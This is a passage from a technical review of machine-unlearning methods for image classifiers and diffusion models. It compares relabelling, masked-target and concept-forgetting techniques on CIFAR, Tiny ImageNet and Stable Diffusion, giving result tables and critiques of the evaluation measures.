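The third experiment makes the first two reasons less convincing. Ha and colleagues used ResNet-18 and removed the class even more completely than Zhou and colleagues did, yet retained accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. The learning rate, the number of training steps and the choice of class remain possible explanations. Surprisingly, Zhou and colleagues' search for a learning rate did not find a setting this good, and their figure of 82.18% probably understates what random labels can achieve.

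The reverse happened on CIFAR-100. When Ha and colleagues removed ten classes with random labels, test accuracy on the retained classes fell from 75.76% to 17.94%. Zhou and colleagues also removed ten classes, but their retained accuracy was 59.97% afterwards. Both papers propose a competing method, so neither team had a strong reason to get the best results from random labels. A single figure for the damage that relabelling does is therefore of little use without the training settings.

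Boundary Shrink was supposed to do less damage by choosing the nearest wrong class. It beat random labels on retained accuracy in the first two experiments and lost in the third. Zhou and colleagues also tried both methods on other data and other networks. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and Swin-T and ViT-S are small vision transformers. All the figures are retained accuracy on test images after the removal of one class:

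| Data and network | Original (%) | Retrained (%) | Random labels (%) | Boundary Shrink (%) | DELETE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.31 | 95.20 | 82.18 | 84.56 | 95.03 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.02 | 92.49 | 88.16 | 82.79 | 92.08 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 82.68 | 82.77 | 70.42 | 58.18 | 83.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 75.73 | 76.44 | 68.51 | 65.59 | 77.21 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.79 | 77.64 | 66.99 | 68.46 | 76.57 |
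| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 64.15 | 64.42 | 58.84 | 57.85 | 62.15 |
| Ten faces, ResNet-18 | 99.22 | 98.89 | 97.22 | 97.33 | 97.67 |

Boundary Shrink's worst result is on Swin-T, where it lowered accuracy on the kept classes by 24.5 points and the network still classified 2.50% of the forgotten class correctly. Relabelling with the nearest wrong class may be risky when that class shares many features with the forgotten one. Alternatively, a single gradient step across the boundary, which Chen and colleagues tested on convolutional networks, may pick worse labels on a transformer.

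Removing one face did little damage to the others in this experiment. Fine-tuning on random labels removed the person completely and lowered retained accuracy by two points. The network had first learnt to distinguish 100 other people, so its features probably did not depend much on any one of the ten faces in the test. In Chen and colleagues' face experiment, which also started from a pretrained network, random labels lowered retained accuracy by 3.7 points, while Boundary Shrink raised it slightly, from 98.87% to 99.72%.

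Fine-tuning on random labels did much worse at semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Zhou and colleagues scored each class by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of their combined area. The retrained model averaged 71.55% on the kept classes and scored zero on the forgotten one. The model fine-tuned on random labels averaged only 45.06% on the kept classes and still scored 22.26% on the forgotten one.

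### What retain data changes

The plainest test of retain data takes one method and runs it with and without. Zhou and colleagues did this for SalUn. To choose which weights to update, SalUn computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set and builds a mask m, in which

mᵢ = 1 if |∂ℓ/∂wᵢ| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold γ sets how many weights may change. Training on random labels then uses the step w ← w − η m ⊙ ∇L(w), where ⊙ multiplies the mask m and the gradient ∇L(w) entry by entry, so weights with a mask value of 0 do not change.

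SalUn's retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was 70.18% without retain data and 93.91% with it. On CIFAR-100, it was 59.73% without retain data and 74.27% with it. Retain data also improved the forgetting, lowering forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 10.50% to 0.10%. A likely reason is that a developer with retain data can take larger steps, because training on the retained images repairs the damage as it occurs.

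Without retain data, choosing which weights to update did not help on CIFAR-10. SalUn's accuracy on the kept classes was 70.18%, twelve points below that of plain random labels. Ha and colleagues also found SalUn slightly worse than random labels, at 89.09% against 91.41%. SalUn's mask selects weights that are important for recognizing automobiles, but many of those weights are also important for recognizing trucks. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that edit the weights most important to the forget set.

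When fine-tuning also uses retain data, the effect of the wrong labels is hard to isolate. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the retain set alone, without wrong labels. Retained accuracy was 93.83% on CIFAR-10 and 74.15% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as with SalUn, and forget accuracy fell to zero as well. The argument for adding wrong labels is then speed, since Graves and colleagues found that relabelling removes a class in fewer epochs.

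Wang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 suggest that relabelling can do very little damage to the kept classes when the network also trains on images from those classes. The table gives accuracy on the kept classes, apparently measured on test images. The "guided labels" column gives results for their own label rule without the added noise.

| Network and class | Original (%) | Guided labels (%) | "Amnesiac" (%) | Fine-tuning on retain data (%) |
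|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, rocket | 76.30 | 75.46 | 73.59 | 65.43 |
| ResNet-18, mushroom | 76.38 | 76.07 | 73.22 | 63.90 |
| ViT, rocket | 92.27 | 91.96 | 90.53 | 84.26 |
| ViT, mushroom | 92.20 | 91.79 | 89.95 | 84.15 |

Guided labels lowered accuracy on the kept classes by less than one point in every case, although the network still recognised between 3% and 10% of the removed class. If the "Amnesiac" column shows random wrong labels, as it probably does, they lowered it by 1.7 to 3.2 points here. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-18 on five more classes and found that the choice of class made little difference, with losses between 2.9 and 3.7 points.

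In the last column, five epochs of fine-tuning on correctly labelled images of the kept classes caused a drop of 8 to 12 points. Since no labels were wrong, the likely cause is a learning rate that was too high for a trained network. Some of the damage that papers attribute to relabelling may have the same cause.

Careful tuning seems to prevent most of it. Cadet and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings for each of 18 methods before comparing them on nine pairings of data set and network. One of the methods was Successive Random Labels, which also trains on the retain set. They scored each method by its total relative deviation from the retrained model:

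RetDev = |RA/RA* − 1| + |FA/FA* − 1| + |TA/TA* − 1|

RA, FA and TA are accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and the asterisk marks the retrained model's accuracy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Successive Random Labels scored 0.06, where 0 is a perfect match. It classified 52% of the test images correctly, compared with 55% for the retrained model and 56% for the original.

Overall, the method ranked fifth on this measure and fourth on resistance to a membership inference attack. These ranks overstate its performance, because tied methods share a rank and eight methods finished ahead of it on each measure. Fine-tuning on retain data alone tied for first on the accuracy measure. But the forget set was a random tenth of the training images, and Cadet and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for whole classes.

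### Soft targets as a way to do without retain data

Zhou and colleagues designed DELETE, which trains on the masked target, to protect the kept classes without retain data. In their tests, its accuracy on those classes stayed within 0.2 points of the retrained model's on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on Tiny ImageNet. Forget accuracy on test images was zero each time. On Swin-T, where Boundary Shrink did badly, DELETE scored slightly higher than the retrained model. Its score is 83.09% in the paper and 83.61% in the supplement.

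When Zhou and colleagues flattened the masked target, accuracy on the retained classes fell as low as 18.81% on test images and from 100% to 17.51% on training images. Guessing among nine classes would give 11%, so the flattest target destroyed nearly everything the network had learnt, including its memory of individual training images. This probably happened because a flat target keeps pushing the correct score down long after the automobile class is gone, as in the calculation for the truck image.

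The advantage grew with the number of classes removed. Zhou and colleagues forgot between 1 and 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and measured retained accuracy on test images:

| Classes removed | Retrained (%) | Random labels (%) | Boundary Shrink (%) | SalUn without retain data (%) | DELETE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.64 | 66.99 | 68.46 | 59.73 | 76.57 |
| 2 | 78.09 | 65.97 | 60.10 | 56.60 | 76.78 |
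| 5 | 78.63 | 63.51 | 63.68 | 64.64 | 77.76 |
| 10 | 79.08 | 59.97 | 59.19 | 53.84 | 77.61 |
| 20 | 80.35 | 59.35 | 61.90 | 62.31 | 79.30 |

The retrained model improves down the table because removing more classes leaves it fewer to confuse. Fine-tuning on random labels does worse, and its gap from retraining grows from 10.7 to 21.0 points. DELETE's gap stays between 0.9 and 1.5 points. Boundary Shrink and SalUn vary without a clear trend, which suggests that chance or the choice of learning rate affects them more than the number of classes does. Part of the decline with random labels may come from the amount of training, because 20 epochs on 20 classes include twenty times as many wrongly labelled images as 20 epochs on one class.

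Having to choose a new learning rate for every request is a practical problem. When Zhou and colleagues kept the rate fixed while changing the number of classes, every method except DELETE either produced too little forgetting or lowered accuracy on the kept classes.

DELETE also did well at removing backdoors. Zhou and colleagues added a small pattern and a wrong label to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, so that the pattern later triggered the wrong prediction. For a three-by-three-pixel pattern, reconstructing the pattern and then unlearning it with DELETE reduced its success rate from 98.80% to 1.00%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 83.81% to 83.50%. With gradient ascent in place of DELETE, the pattern still worked 7.96% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 79.31%.

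Ha and colleagues, a rival team, reported worse results for DELETE. They found almost no damage when it removed one class of CIFAR-10, but larger removals did more. Removing ten classes of Tiny ImageNet lowered retained accuracy on training images from 99.6% to 90.31%. Removing 500 people from a face-recognition network lowered it from 99.16% to 86.83%, while retraining gave 98.93%. If these results hold, the masked target reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it, and a company that has to honour hundreds of deletion requests at once would still notice the loss of accuracy.

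### Damage close to the forgotten class

A good average can hide a bad result for one class. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images of the nine kept classes. If a network starts to misclassify 300 of the 1,000 trucks and nothing else, retained accuracy falls by only 3.3 points, while accuracy on trucks falls by 30. (Retained accuracy also misses the loss of precision when forgotten images flood into a kept class.)

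Ha and colleagues looked for local damage by averaging the feature vectors of the forgotten class and ranking the kept test images by their distance from that average. They then measured accuracy on the nearest 10%, 5% and 2% (900, 450 and 180 images). If the forgotten class is automobile, most of these images are presumably trucks.

| Model | All kept test images (%) | Nearest 10% (%) | Nearest 5% (%) | Nearest 2% (%) |
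|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 77.56 | 71.78 | 57.78 |
| Retrained | 94.71 | 84.11 | 81.56 | 81.11 |
| Random labels | 91.41 | 71.33 | 67.56 | 61.67 |
| Boundary Shrink | 87.23 | 66.33 | 60.89 | 54.44 |
| SalUn | 89.09 | 73.22 | 69.33 | 63.89 |
| DELETE | 94.03 | 78.78 | 76.67 | 74.44 |

With random labels, the loss was 2.6 points over all the kept images but 6.2 points on the tenth of them nearest the forgotten class. With Boundary Shrink, the losses were 6.8 and 11.2 points. So far, these results support Ha and colleagues' claim that the damage is worst near the forgotten class.

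The nearest 2% of images seem to contradict it, because the model fine-tuned on random labels scores 61.67% on them and the original model scores 57.78%. But the original is a poor standard for these images because it often labels a truck that looks very much like an automobile "automobile". Once that class is removed, the network outputs its second-ranked class, which is often the correct one, "truck". Deleting the automobile output would correct many of these mistakes without changing any weights.

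The retrained model also has no automobile class to confuse with trucks, so it is a fairer comparison than the original model. The model fine-tuned on random labels falls short of the retrained model by 3.3 points over all the kept images, 12.8 on the tenth nearest the forgotten class, 14.0 on the nearest twentieth and 19.4 on the nearest 2%. For Boundary Shrink, the shortfall rises from 7.5 to 26.7 points. The damage increases steadily towards the forgotten class, and comparing with the original model hides part of it.

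Most of the damage is still outside the nearest tenth of the images. A model fine-tuned on random labels misclassifies about 300 more of the 9,000 images than a retrained model does, and about 115 of these are in the nearest tenth. Boundary Shrink misclassifies about 670 more, with about 160 in the nearest tenth. A developer who checked only the most similar class would miss more than half of these errors with either method.

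The figures for the smallest groups also need some caution. Ha and colleagues describe the results as averages over three runs, but every figure for these groups corresponds to a whole number of images, out of 180 for the nearest 2% and out of 450 for the nearest 5%. Averages over three runs would rarely all correspond to whole numbers, so these figures probably come from a single run. If so, random labels and the original differ by seven images on the nearest 2%.

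### The over-unlearning measure

Testing on nearby kept images requires kept images, which a developer may no longer have. Ha and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the forget set and the original model. It works as follows:

1. Take a forget-set image and alter its pixels to raise the original model's loss on the true label. Ha and colleagues start from a small random change and take three gradient steps of 0.01, with no pixel changing by more than ε = 0.03. The altered image x′ should lie near or just over the boundary of the forgotten class.
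2. Run x′ through the original model and compute the masked target t(x′).
3. Run x′ through the unlearned model, which gives the output p(x′).
4. Measure how far apart the two are, and average over all the altered images.

As a formula, this is

OU@ε = average over x′ of D(t(x′) ‖ p(x′))

For D, Ha and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of probabilities with their midpoint m = (t + p)/2:

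JS(t, p) = ½ KL(t ‖ m) + ½ KL(p ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output and the masked target is zero when they agree and log 2, or about 0.69, when they assign probability to no class in common. For example, if an altered automobile has the masked target 0.70 for truck, 0.10 for cat and 0.20 for ship, an unlearned model that splits its probability equally among the three scores 0.07. A model that assigns all its probability to truck scores 0.12, and one that assigns it all to cat scores 0.53.

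The table gives the results with one class removed from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100. A lower score means less over-unlearning by this measure.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.2384 | 0.2545 |
| SalUn | 0.1664 | 0.4481 |
| Random labels | 0.1561 | 0.4450 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.1435 | 0.4466 |
| DELETE | 0.1216 | 0.2405 |
| Spotter | 0.0228 | 0.0314 |

The high scores on CIFAR-100 are consistent with the collapse of retained accuracy there, to 17.94% for random labels and 11.19% for Boundary Shrink. The measure works as a rough indicator that a network has been badly damaged.

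The score is less reliable for finer comparisons. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Shrink scores better than random labels, even though it is less accurate on the kept images at every distance from the forgotten class. The retrained model scores worse than both, although it is the least damaged of the three and the most accurate of all on kept images near the forgotten class.

The reason is that, in step 2, Ha and colleagues assume the original model's masked output is the right answer near the boundary, so any departure from it counts as damage. But a retrained model has never learnt to separate automobiles from trucks, and it may confidently label an altered automobile "truck" where the original model's masked output is divided. The measure penalises that confidence, as the example with the score of 0.12 shows. The altered pixels add to the problem because they exploit weaknesses of the original model.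 They may push its output towards "ship" on a picture that still looks like an automobile to a person, and a model with different weights need not respond the same way.

Ha and colleagues want a network that no longer recognises the class but otherwise behaves as the original did, and they acknowledge that they do not treat the retrained model as the standard. Preserving the original behaviour is sensible for a company whose customers rely on it. For someone who wants a model that was never trained on their photographs, a low score can be a bad sign, because it means that the network still ranks the other classes as it did when it could recognise their face.

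Replacing the gradient steps with random noise gives similar results. On CIFAR-10, the score is 0.2041 for random labels and 0.1569 for Boundary Shrink. The main difficulty is therefore the reference output rather than the choice of alteration.

### Training on altered images

Ha and colleagues' own method, Spotter, turns the measure into part of the training. It starts from the same loss as DELETE, the divergence KL(t ‖ p) on the forget-set images, and adds the same divergence on their altered versions:

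L = λ₁ · KL on the original images + (1 − λ₁) · KL on the altered images

With λ₁ = 0.7, the altered images have 30% of the weight. The added term trains the network to keep its old ranking of the kept classes in the region where automobiles border on trucks and ships. Spotter also has a term that scatters the feature vectors of the forgotten class, to make the class harder to relearn.

Spotter's over-unlearning score is five times lower than DELETE's, which is unsurprising because Spotter trains on nearly the same quantity that the score measures. Accuracy on real kept images is a more independent check, and the gain there is smaller. On the nearest tenth of kept images, 900 in all, Spotter reaches 80.56% and DELETE 78.78%, a difference of 16 images. Retraining reaches 84.11%.

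The following table shows how the added term affects retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. In the SalUn column, Ha and colleagues add the term to relabelling with random labels. The other two columns use the masked target, first alone and then with the scattering term.

| Weight on altered images | SalUn (%) | Masked target (%) | Masked target with scattering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.09 | 94.22 | 93.71 |
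| 30% | 93.09 | 94.19 | 93.91 |
| 70% | 93.84 | 94.18 | 93.88 |

With the masked target alone, the altered images don't improve Spotter's over-unlearning score, which is already 0.0115 without them. With the scattering term added, they improve the score from 0.0485 to 0.0197, so they mainly repair damage that the scattering causes. With the masked target alone and no altered images, Spotter has the same loss as DELETE, yet the same paper reports a score of 0.1216 for DELETE. The obvious explanation is different training settings, which would account for most of the gap that the paper presents as an advantage of Spotter.

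The remedy helps relabelling much more. Adding the altered images to SalUn raised retained accuracy from 89.09% to 93.84%, close to the original model's 93.98%. The developer needs only the forget set and a copy of the original model to do this. The altered images substitute for retain data because the original model labels many of them as kept classes. But when Ha and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes with SalUn, adding both of Spotter's extra terms raised retained accuracy on test images from 17.27% to 48.32%, still 27 points below the original model.

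## When the label and the concept do not coincide

A request to forget automobiles can mean at least three things:

- Remove the label. The classifier should stop giving the answer "automobile". Deleting that output from the head is enough.
- Remove the influence of certain examples. The model should behave as if it had never trained on the 5,000 automobile images.
- Remove the concept. The model should no longer be able to recognise automobiles at all, whatever images it learnt them from.

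In most experiments so far, the forget set was every image of one class, and that class had its own output. Zero forget accuracy then satisfies the first request and matches what retraining would give for the second. It may not satisfy the third, because an automobile may be parked in the background of a photograph labelled "truck". Real requests also need not follow the classes a developer chose.

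### What retraining leaves in place

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that retraining a model without certain pictures does not remove a pattern that it will learn from many others. Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Because it never trained on unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, it is in effect a model retrained without them. However, its training data include people's own photographs of the character, for example from Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces something very like him.

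Ha and colleagues cite this argument when they call retraining a partly limited standard for classes and concepts.

Deleting more data before retraining requires someone to decide where to stop, and the retrained model is only as well defined as the forget set they choose. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him would still leave pictures of people dressed as him for Halloween. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would remove far more than anyone asked for. The same difficulty arises when a person wants their photographs erased, because they may also appear in family pictures or in the background of a stranger's.

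Retraining is still a useful standard. If someone objects that a company used their data without consent, retraining without that data addresses the objection, and Bogen and colleagues accept that this may be enough. The model can still infer things about that person from other people's data, but this may not matter if those people consented. Retraining also lets us measure how much the model should still recognise, which is sometimes well above zero.

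### Four cases with the same forget set

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, distinguish the images the developer receives, the classes the model predicts and the concept it should forget. Their examples use CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. The group "people" contains baby, boy, girl, man and woman. In all four examples, the developer receives the images of boys and girls.

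| Case | What the model predicts | What it should forget |
|---|---|---|
| All matched | The 100 narrow classes, including "boy" and "girl" | Boys and girls |
| Target mismatch | The 100 narrow classes | All people |
| Model mismatch | The 20 broad classes, including "people" | Boys and girls |
| Data mismatch | The 20 broad classes | All people |

The next table shows how often ResNet-18 still classified training images of the unwanted concept correctly. In the last two rows, the correct answer is "people". The retrained model was trained without any images of the concept, so someone had already identified those images.

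| Case | Retrained (%) | Random labels (%) | SalUn (%) | Boundary Shrink (%) | Gradient ascent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 12.88 | 1.33 |
| Target mismatch | 0.00 | 58.89 | 59.64 | 40.44 | 21.38 |
| Model mismatch | 88.22 | 80.11 | 66.33 | 18.11 | 6.78 |
| Data mismatch | 0.00 | 89.78 | 72.93 | 15.38 | 6.00 |

Random labels worked in the first case and failed in the second because they removed only the classes that were relabelled. Boys and girls make up two fifths of the people, and babies, men and women make up the other three fifths. A network that misclassifies every boy and girl but still recognises 98% of the other three classes would score 0.6 × 98, or 58.8%. The measured figure is 58.89%.

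Data mismatch is harder because boys and men share the label "people". Suppose that the feature extractor cannot tell boys and girls from other people, and that every image counts equally in training. Two fifths of the images of people now have random wrong labels, and the rest are still labelled "people". The loss is lowest when the network gives "people" a probability of 0.6 and each of the other 19 classes about 0.02. The network therefore still predicts "people", even for the boys and girls whose labels the developer changed.

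This explanation assumes that the network also trained on the remaining images. The formula that Zhu and colleagues give for random labels includes only the forget set, but random labelling took as long to run as fine-tuning on all the remaining images, so it probably used them. Boundary Shrink, which does not train on the remaining images, ran much faster. It had no correctly labelled men and women to keep the network recognising people, and it reduced accuracy on people to 15.38%. It also lowered test accuracy to 72.28%, compared with 80.15% for retraining.

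In model mismatch, random labels seem to do quite well, with 80.11% against the retrained model's 88.22%. They do much worse on membership inference, where the score is the share of boys and girls that the attack classifies as outside the training data. This was 99.00% for random labels and 25.78% for the retrained model. The calculation above suggests that the gap arises because the network still classifies most of the relabelled children as "people", but with much less confidence than it does a man, so the attack can pick out almost all of them.

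Model mismatch and data mismatch start from the same network and the same forget set, and differ only in what the request is intended to remove. The correct accuracy on boys and girls is 88.22% in one case and zero in the other, so a procedure given only the network and the images cannot be right in both unless someone also specifies what the request means.

### How TARF looks for the rest of the concept

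The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, target-aware forgetting or TARF, uses gradient ascent instead of wrong labels. Its loss is

L = −k(t) · (average loss on the forget set) + average of τ(x) · ℓ(x, y) over the remaining images

Here k(t) is the strength of the forgetting, which shrinks as training goes on, and τ(x) is 1 if the network should train on image x and 0 if it should skip it. The method has three phases:

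1. Raise the loss on the boys and girls, with every τ set to zero. Record how much the loss changes on all the other images.
2. Skip the images whose loss changed by more than a threshold β, because they probably belong to the same concept. Train on the others with their true labels while continuing to raise the loss on the forget set.
3. Stop the forgetting term and continue ordinary training on the selected images.

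The first phase uses the spillover between classes with similar features, which causes damage in ordinary relabelling. Lowering the score for "boy" should affect "man" and "baby" more than "tractor", and TARF uses this difference to find images to forget beyond those it was given.

Spillover also explains gradient ascent's results in the table. In data mismatch, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on all people to 6.00%, with a test accuracy of 79.23%. Damaging the whole "people" class was the goal there, but in model mismatch the same damage was a serious error.

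The printed formula for the forgetting strength is k(t) = k · (T − t − t₀)/T, where T is the length of training and t₀ is a setting. The strength becomes negative near the end of training, which would teach the network the forgotten images again. The third phase makes sense only if the strength instead stays at zero from that point on.

In data mismatch, TARF reduced accuracy on people to 0.00%, with a test accuracy of 78.98%. This is a clear success compared with random labels, but accuracy on people was only six points lower than with gradient ascent alone, at almost the same test accuracy. TARF's results in model mismatch are more impressive. Its membership inference score was 26.00%, almost exactly the retrained model's 25.78%. On CIFAR-10, TARF scored 17.82% and the retrained model 20.57%.

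Zhu and colleagues also tested how to handle the extra classes found in the first phase. Raising the loss on these classes and leaving them out of training gave similar forgetting, but leaving them out preserved more accuracy on the retained classes. Leaving a class out therefore does less harm if it was identified by mistake.

In target mismatch, Zhu and colleagues still assume that the developer knows how many of the remaining classes belong to the concept. For "people" the number is three, and TARF has to find which three. A request to forget "violent images" would come with no such number, and its examples might not look alike, in which case similar features would be a poor guide to what belongs to the concept.

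### Removing rockets and keeping the other vehicles

Wang and colleagues study model mismatch in more detail. They use CIFAR-20, which is CIFAR-100 with only the 20 broad labels, and remove one narrow class while keeping the rest of its broad class. Rockets, for example, share a broad class with lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors. The original ResNet-18 gave 81.51% of rocket images the right broad label. The model retrained without rockets did so for 1.39%, because the remaining vehicles have little in common with a rocket.

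Sea images behave very differently. Their broad class also contains clouds, forests, mountains and plains, so a model retrained without sea images can still recognise a wide natural landscape. It gives the right broad label to at least 74% of sea images, with either ResNet-18 or a vision transformer. Driving this accuracy to zero would overshoot, because the network would have to learn that the sea is not a natural scene, which a model would not learn merely from the absence of sea images.

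The table shows four more removals with ResNet-18. Each figure is the share of the removed images, apparently test images, that still get the right broad label. The "Amnesiac" column probably gives the results for random wrong labels, as before, and MeGU is the complete method, with guided labels and added noise.

| Removed class | Broad class that stays | Original (%) | Retrained (%) | "Amnesiac" (%) | MeGU (%) |
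|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | Medium-sized mammals | 72.40 | 6.08 | 4.34 | 13.12 |
| Beetle | Insects | 82.64 | 67.71 | 40.97 | 70.40 |
| Whale | Aquatic mammals | 77.08 | 67.27 | 20.92 | 72.55 |
| Skyscraper | Large man-made outdoor things | 90.36 | 67.53 | 5.12 | 69.14 |

For foxes, the result of relabelling is within two points of the result of retraining. This is partly luck, because a model retrained without foxes puts almost none of them in their own broad class. A fox probably looks more like a wolf, which belongs to another broad class, than like the skunks and porcupines in its own. For skyscrapers, the difference is 62 points. A model retrained without skyscrapers would still group two thirds of them with houses, castles and bridges, while the relabelled model does so for about one in twenty.

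The same procedure is well suited to removing an entire broad class. When Wang and colleagues removed the whole class that contains rockets, both retraining and "Amnesiac" reached zero.

Retained accuracy is a poor indicator of the overshoot. After skyscrapers were removed, it was 82.35% with "Amnesiac" and 82.08% with retraining. The average can again hide local damage, because houses, castles, bridges and roads are only 4 of the 99 narrow classes that stay. A developer should therefore check these sibling classes separately. With the vision transformer, the damage was large enough to show in the average. After rockets were removed, retained accuracy was 92.39% with "Amnesiac" and 96.10% with retraining.

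MeGU comes much closer than random labels to the retrained model on beetles, whales and skyscrapers, but the whale result is weaker than it looks. The original network scored 77.08% on whales and the retrained one 67.27%. Leaving the network unchanged would therefore have missed the target by only 9.8 points, so a method that barely forgets can appear to forget the right amount. MeGU's 72.55% is slightly nearer to the original than to the retrained model.

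The membership inference scores, a second check, suggest the opposite. For skyscrapers, the retrained model scored 16.20% and MeGU scored 3.94%. Wang and colleagues count a lower score as better security, but if the aim is to resemble retraining, MeGU has overshot again.

### Relabelling the prompt of an image generator

In an image generator, the class is part of the input. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step it predicts the noise in the current image, guided by a prompt such as "church", and removes some of it. There is no output label to change, so relabelling has to change which images the model produces for the prompt.

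Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, do this by training the model to treat the forgotten prompt c like another prompt c′. Their objective is

L = E ‖ε(xₜ | c′) − ε(xₜ | c)‖² + β · (ordinary training loss on the retain set)

Here xₜ is a forget-set image with added noise, ε is the model's predicted noise, and E is an average over images, noise and prompts. If c is "church" and c′ is "parachute", the first term is zero when both prompts lead to the same prediction. The second term, scaled by β, keeps the model working on the other prompts. As in the classifier version, only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set may change, which in this case means half of the model's weights.

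In the formula as printed, both predictions come from the network being trained. The first term could therefore also reach zero if the network learnt to ignore prompts, or if "parachute" started to produce churches. The second term discourages both outcomes, so the method needs it.

Fan and colleagues tried to make a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 forget airplanes. Plain random labelling and gradient ascent spoiled the pictures of other classes, while a model fine-tuned on retain data still generated airplanes. A retrained model produced clean pictures of something else when prompted with "airplane". SalUn did much the same after 1,000 training steps, compared with 80,000 for retraining. When Fan and colleagues chose the weights to update at random instead of by gradient, the prompt sometimes produced only noise, and pictures of other classes got worse.

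They then removed each of ten classes in turn from Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model. The classes came from Imagenette, a small set of photographs that includes churches, golf balls and garbage trucks. They used a separate classifier to check whether the prompt still produced the forgotten class. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) for the other classes. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value is better.

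| Method | Images without the forgotten class (%) | FID on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 99.82 | 1.22 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 99.40 | 1.49 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 42.54 | 1.30 |

SalUn's lead over Erased Stable Diffusion in forgetting is very small. It did better on five classes, equally well on three and worse on two. Fan and colleagues did not retrain Stable Diffusion because of the cost, so there is no reference for what the model should produce in place of a forgotten class. A score of 100%, like zero forget accuracy, shows only that the output is not the forgotten class, so a picture of pure noise would also count as a success.

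The test also used only one form of prompt, "an image of" followed by the class name. It shows that the name no longer produces the picture, but not that a description such as "a stone building with a steeple and a cross" would also fail, and a user who wants a church can easily try one. SalUn removes the label, but it is still unclear how much of the concept it removes.

In their last experiment, Fan and colleagues targeted a concept directly by trying to stop Stable Diffusion from producing nudity. They had the model generate 800 pictures of nude people as the forget set and 800 of clothed people as the retain set. On prompts known to produce inappropriate images, SalUn produced fewer nude images than either of the other two methods, in every category of body part the researchers counted. Because the model generated the forget set, this procedure does not try to remove the influence of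 any particular training image. Bogen and colleagues call this kind of change output suppression and compare it to alignment techniques. It makes unwanted pictures less likely without guaranteeing that the model cannot produce them.

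## What the network still knows after relabelling

A forget accuracy of zero shows that the network no longer answers "automobile". It may still be able to tell automobiles from everything else, and a short argument gives reason to suspect so:

1. Relabelling constrains only the outputs. The cross-entropy loss depends on an image only through its output probabilities, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, whatever their features are.
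2. The outputs can change through the classifier head alone.
3. A network can therefore reach a forget accuracy of zero with its features intact.

This conclusion is only about what can happen, so researchers have to examine the features of networks fine-tuned on altered labels to find out whether it happens in practice.

### Forgetting through the head alone

The second step needs no training. If a developer subtracts a large enough number from the automobile constant b in the head, no image will get that label again, and the feature extractor stays unchanged.

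In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) used a trained version of this trick to test the usual measures of forgetting. They froze the feature extractor of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained only the head to reproduce the original network's output with the forgotten class masked out. This took 6.2 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for fine-tuning on random labels. The network then misclassified every training image of the forgotten class, and its test accuracy was 95.22%, close to the retrained model's 95.64%.

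In privacy tests of six methods, the one that keeps all the network's original features also came closest to the retrained model under a membership inference attack and second closest in its output probabilities. Random labels did worse on both. A network with all its original features can therefore score better than a relabelled one on measures that use only outputs.

### Forgetting with the head frozen

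Zhou and colleagues tried the opposite restriction. They removed one CIFAR-10 class without retain data, freezing the head and training only the feature extractor. The table compares the test-image results with those of ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all the weights.

| Method | Forget accuracy, all weights free (%) | Forget accuracy, head frozen (%) | Retained accuracy, all weights free (%) | Retained accuracy, head frozen (%) |
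|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1.60 | 6.90 | 82.18 | 85.51 |
| Boundary Shrink | 4.50 | 9.30 | 84.56 | 82.43 |
| Boundary Expanding | 15.00 | 69.60 | 79.37 | 39.13 |
| DELETE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.03 | 95.44 |

With the head frozen, random labels and Boundary Shrink still removed most of the class, so relabelling can work without changing the head. But freezing the head forces the features to change, so the test cannot show where relabelling acts in ordinary fine-tuning, which might produce the same outputs mainly by changing the head.

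Fine-tuning can also move a class's features without erasing what distinguishes them from other classes. For example, the features of automobiles relabelled "truck" can move into the truck region together and still form a tight group that a new head could easily separate from the trucks.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their test that Boundary Expanding causes forgetting mainly in the head. The test is weak evidence, because Boundary Expanding adds an output to the head, and freezing the head may disable part of the method. Retained accuracy also fell to 39.13%, so the features must have changed a great deal, though not in a way that removed the class.

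### A new head on the old features

A more direct test is to train a new head on an unlearned network's features and see how well it recognises the forgotten class. Jeon and colleagues froze the feature extractors of several CIFAR-10 networks, gave each a new head with random weights, and trained the heads on 2% of the original training data, or 1,000 images, of which about 100 would show the forgotten class. They then measured accuracy on test images of that class.

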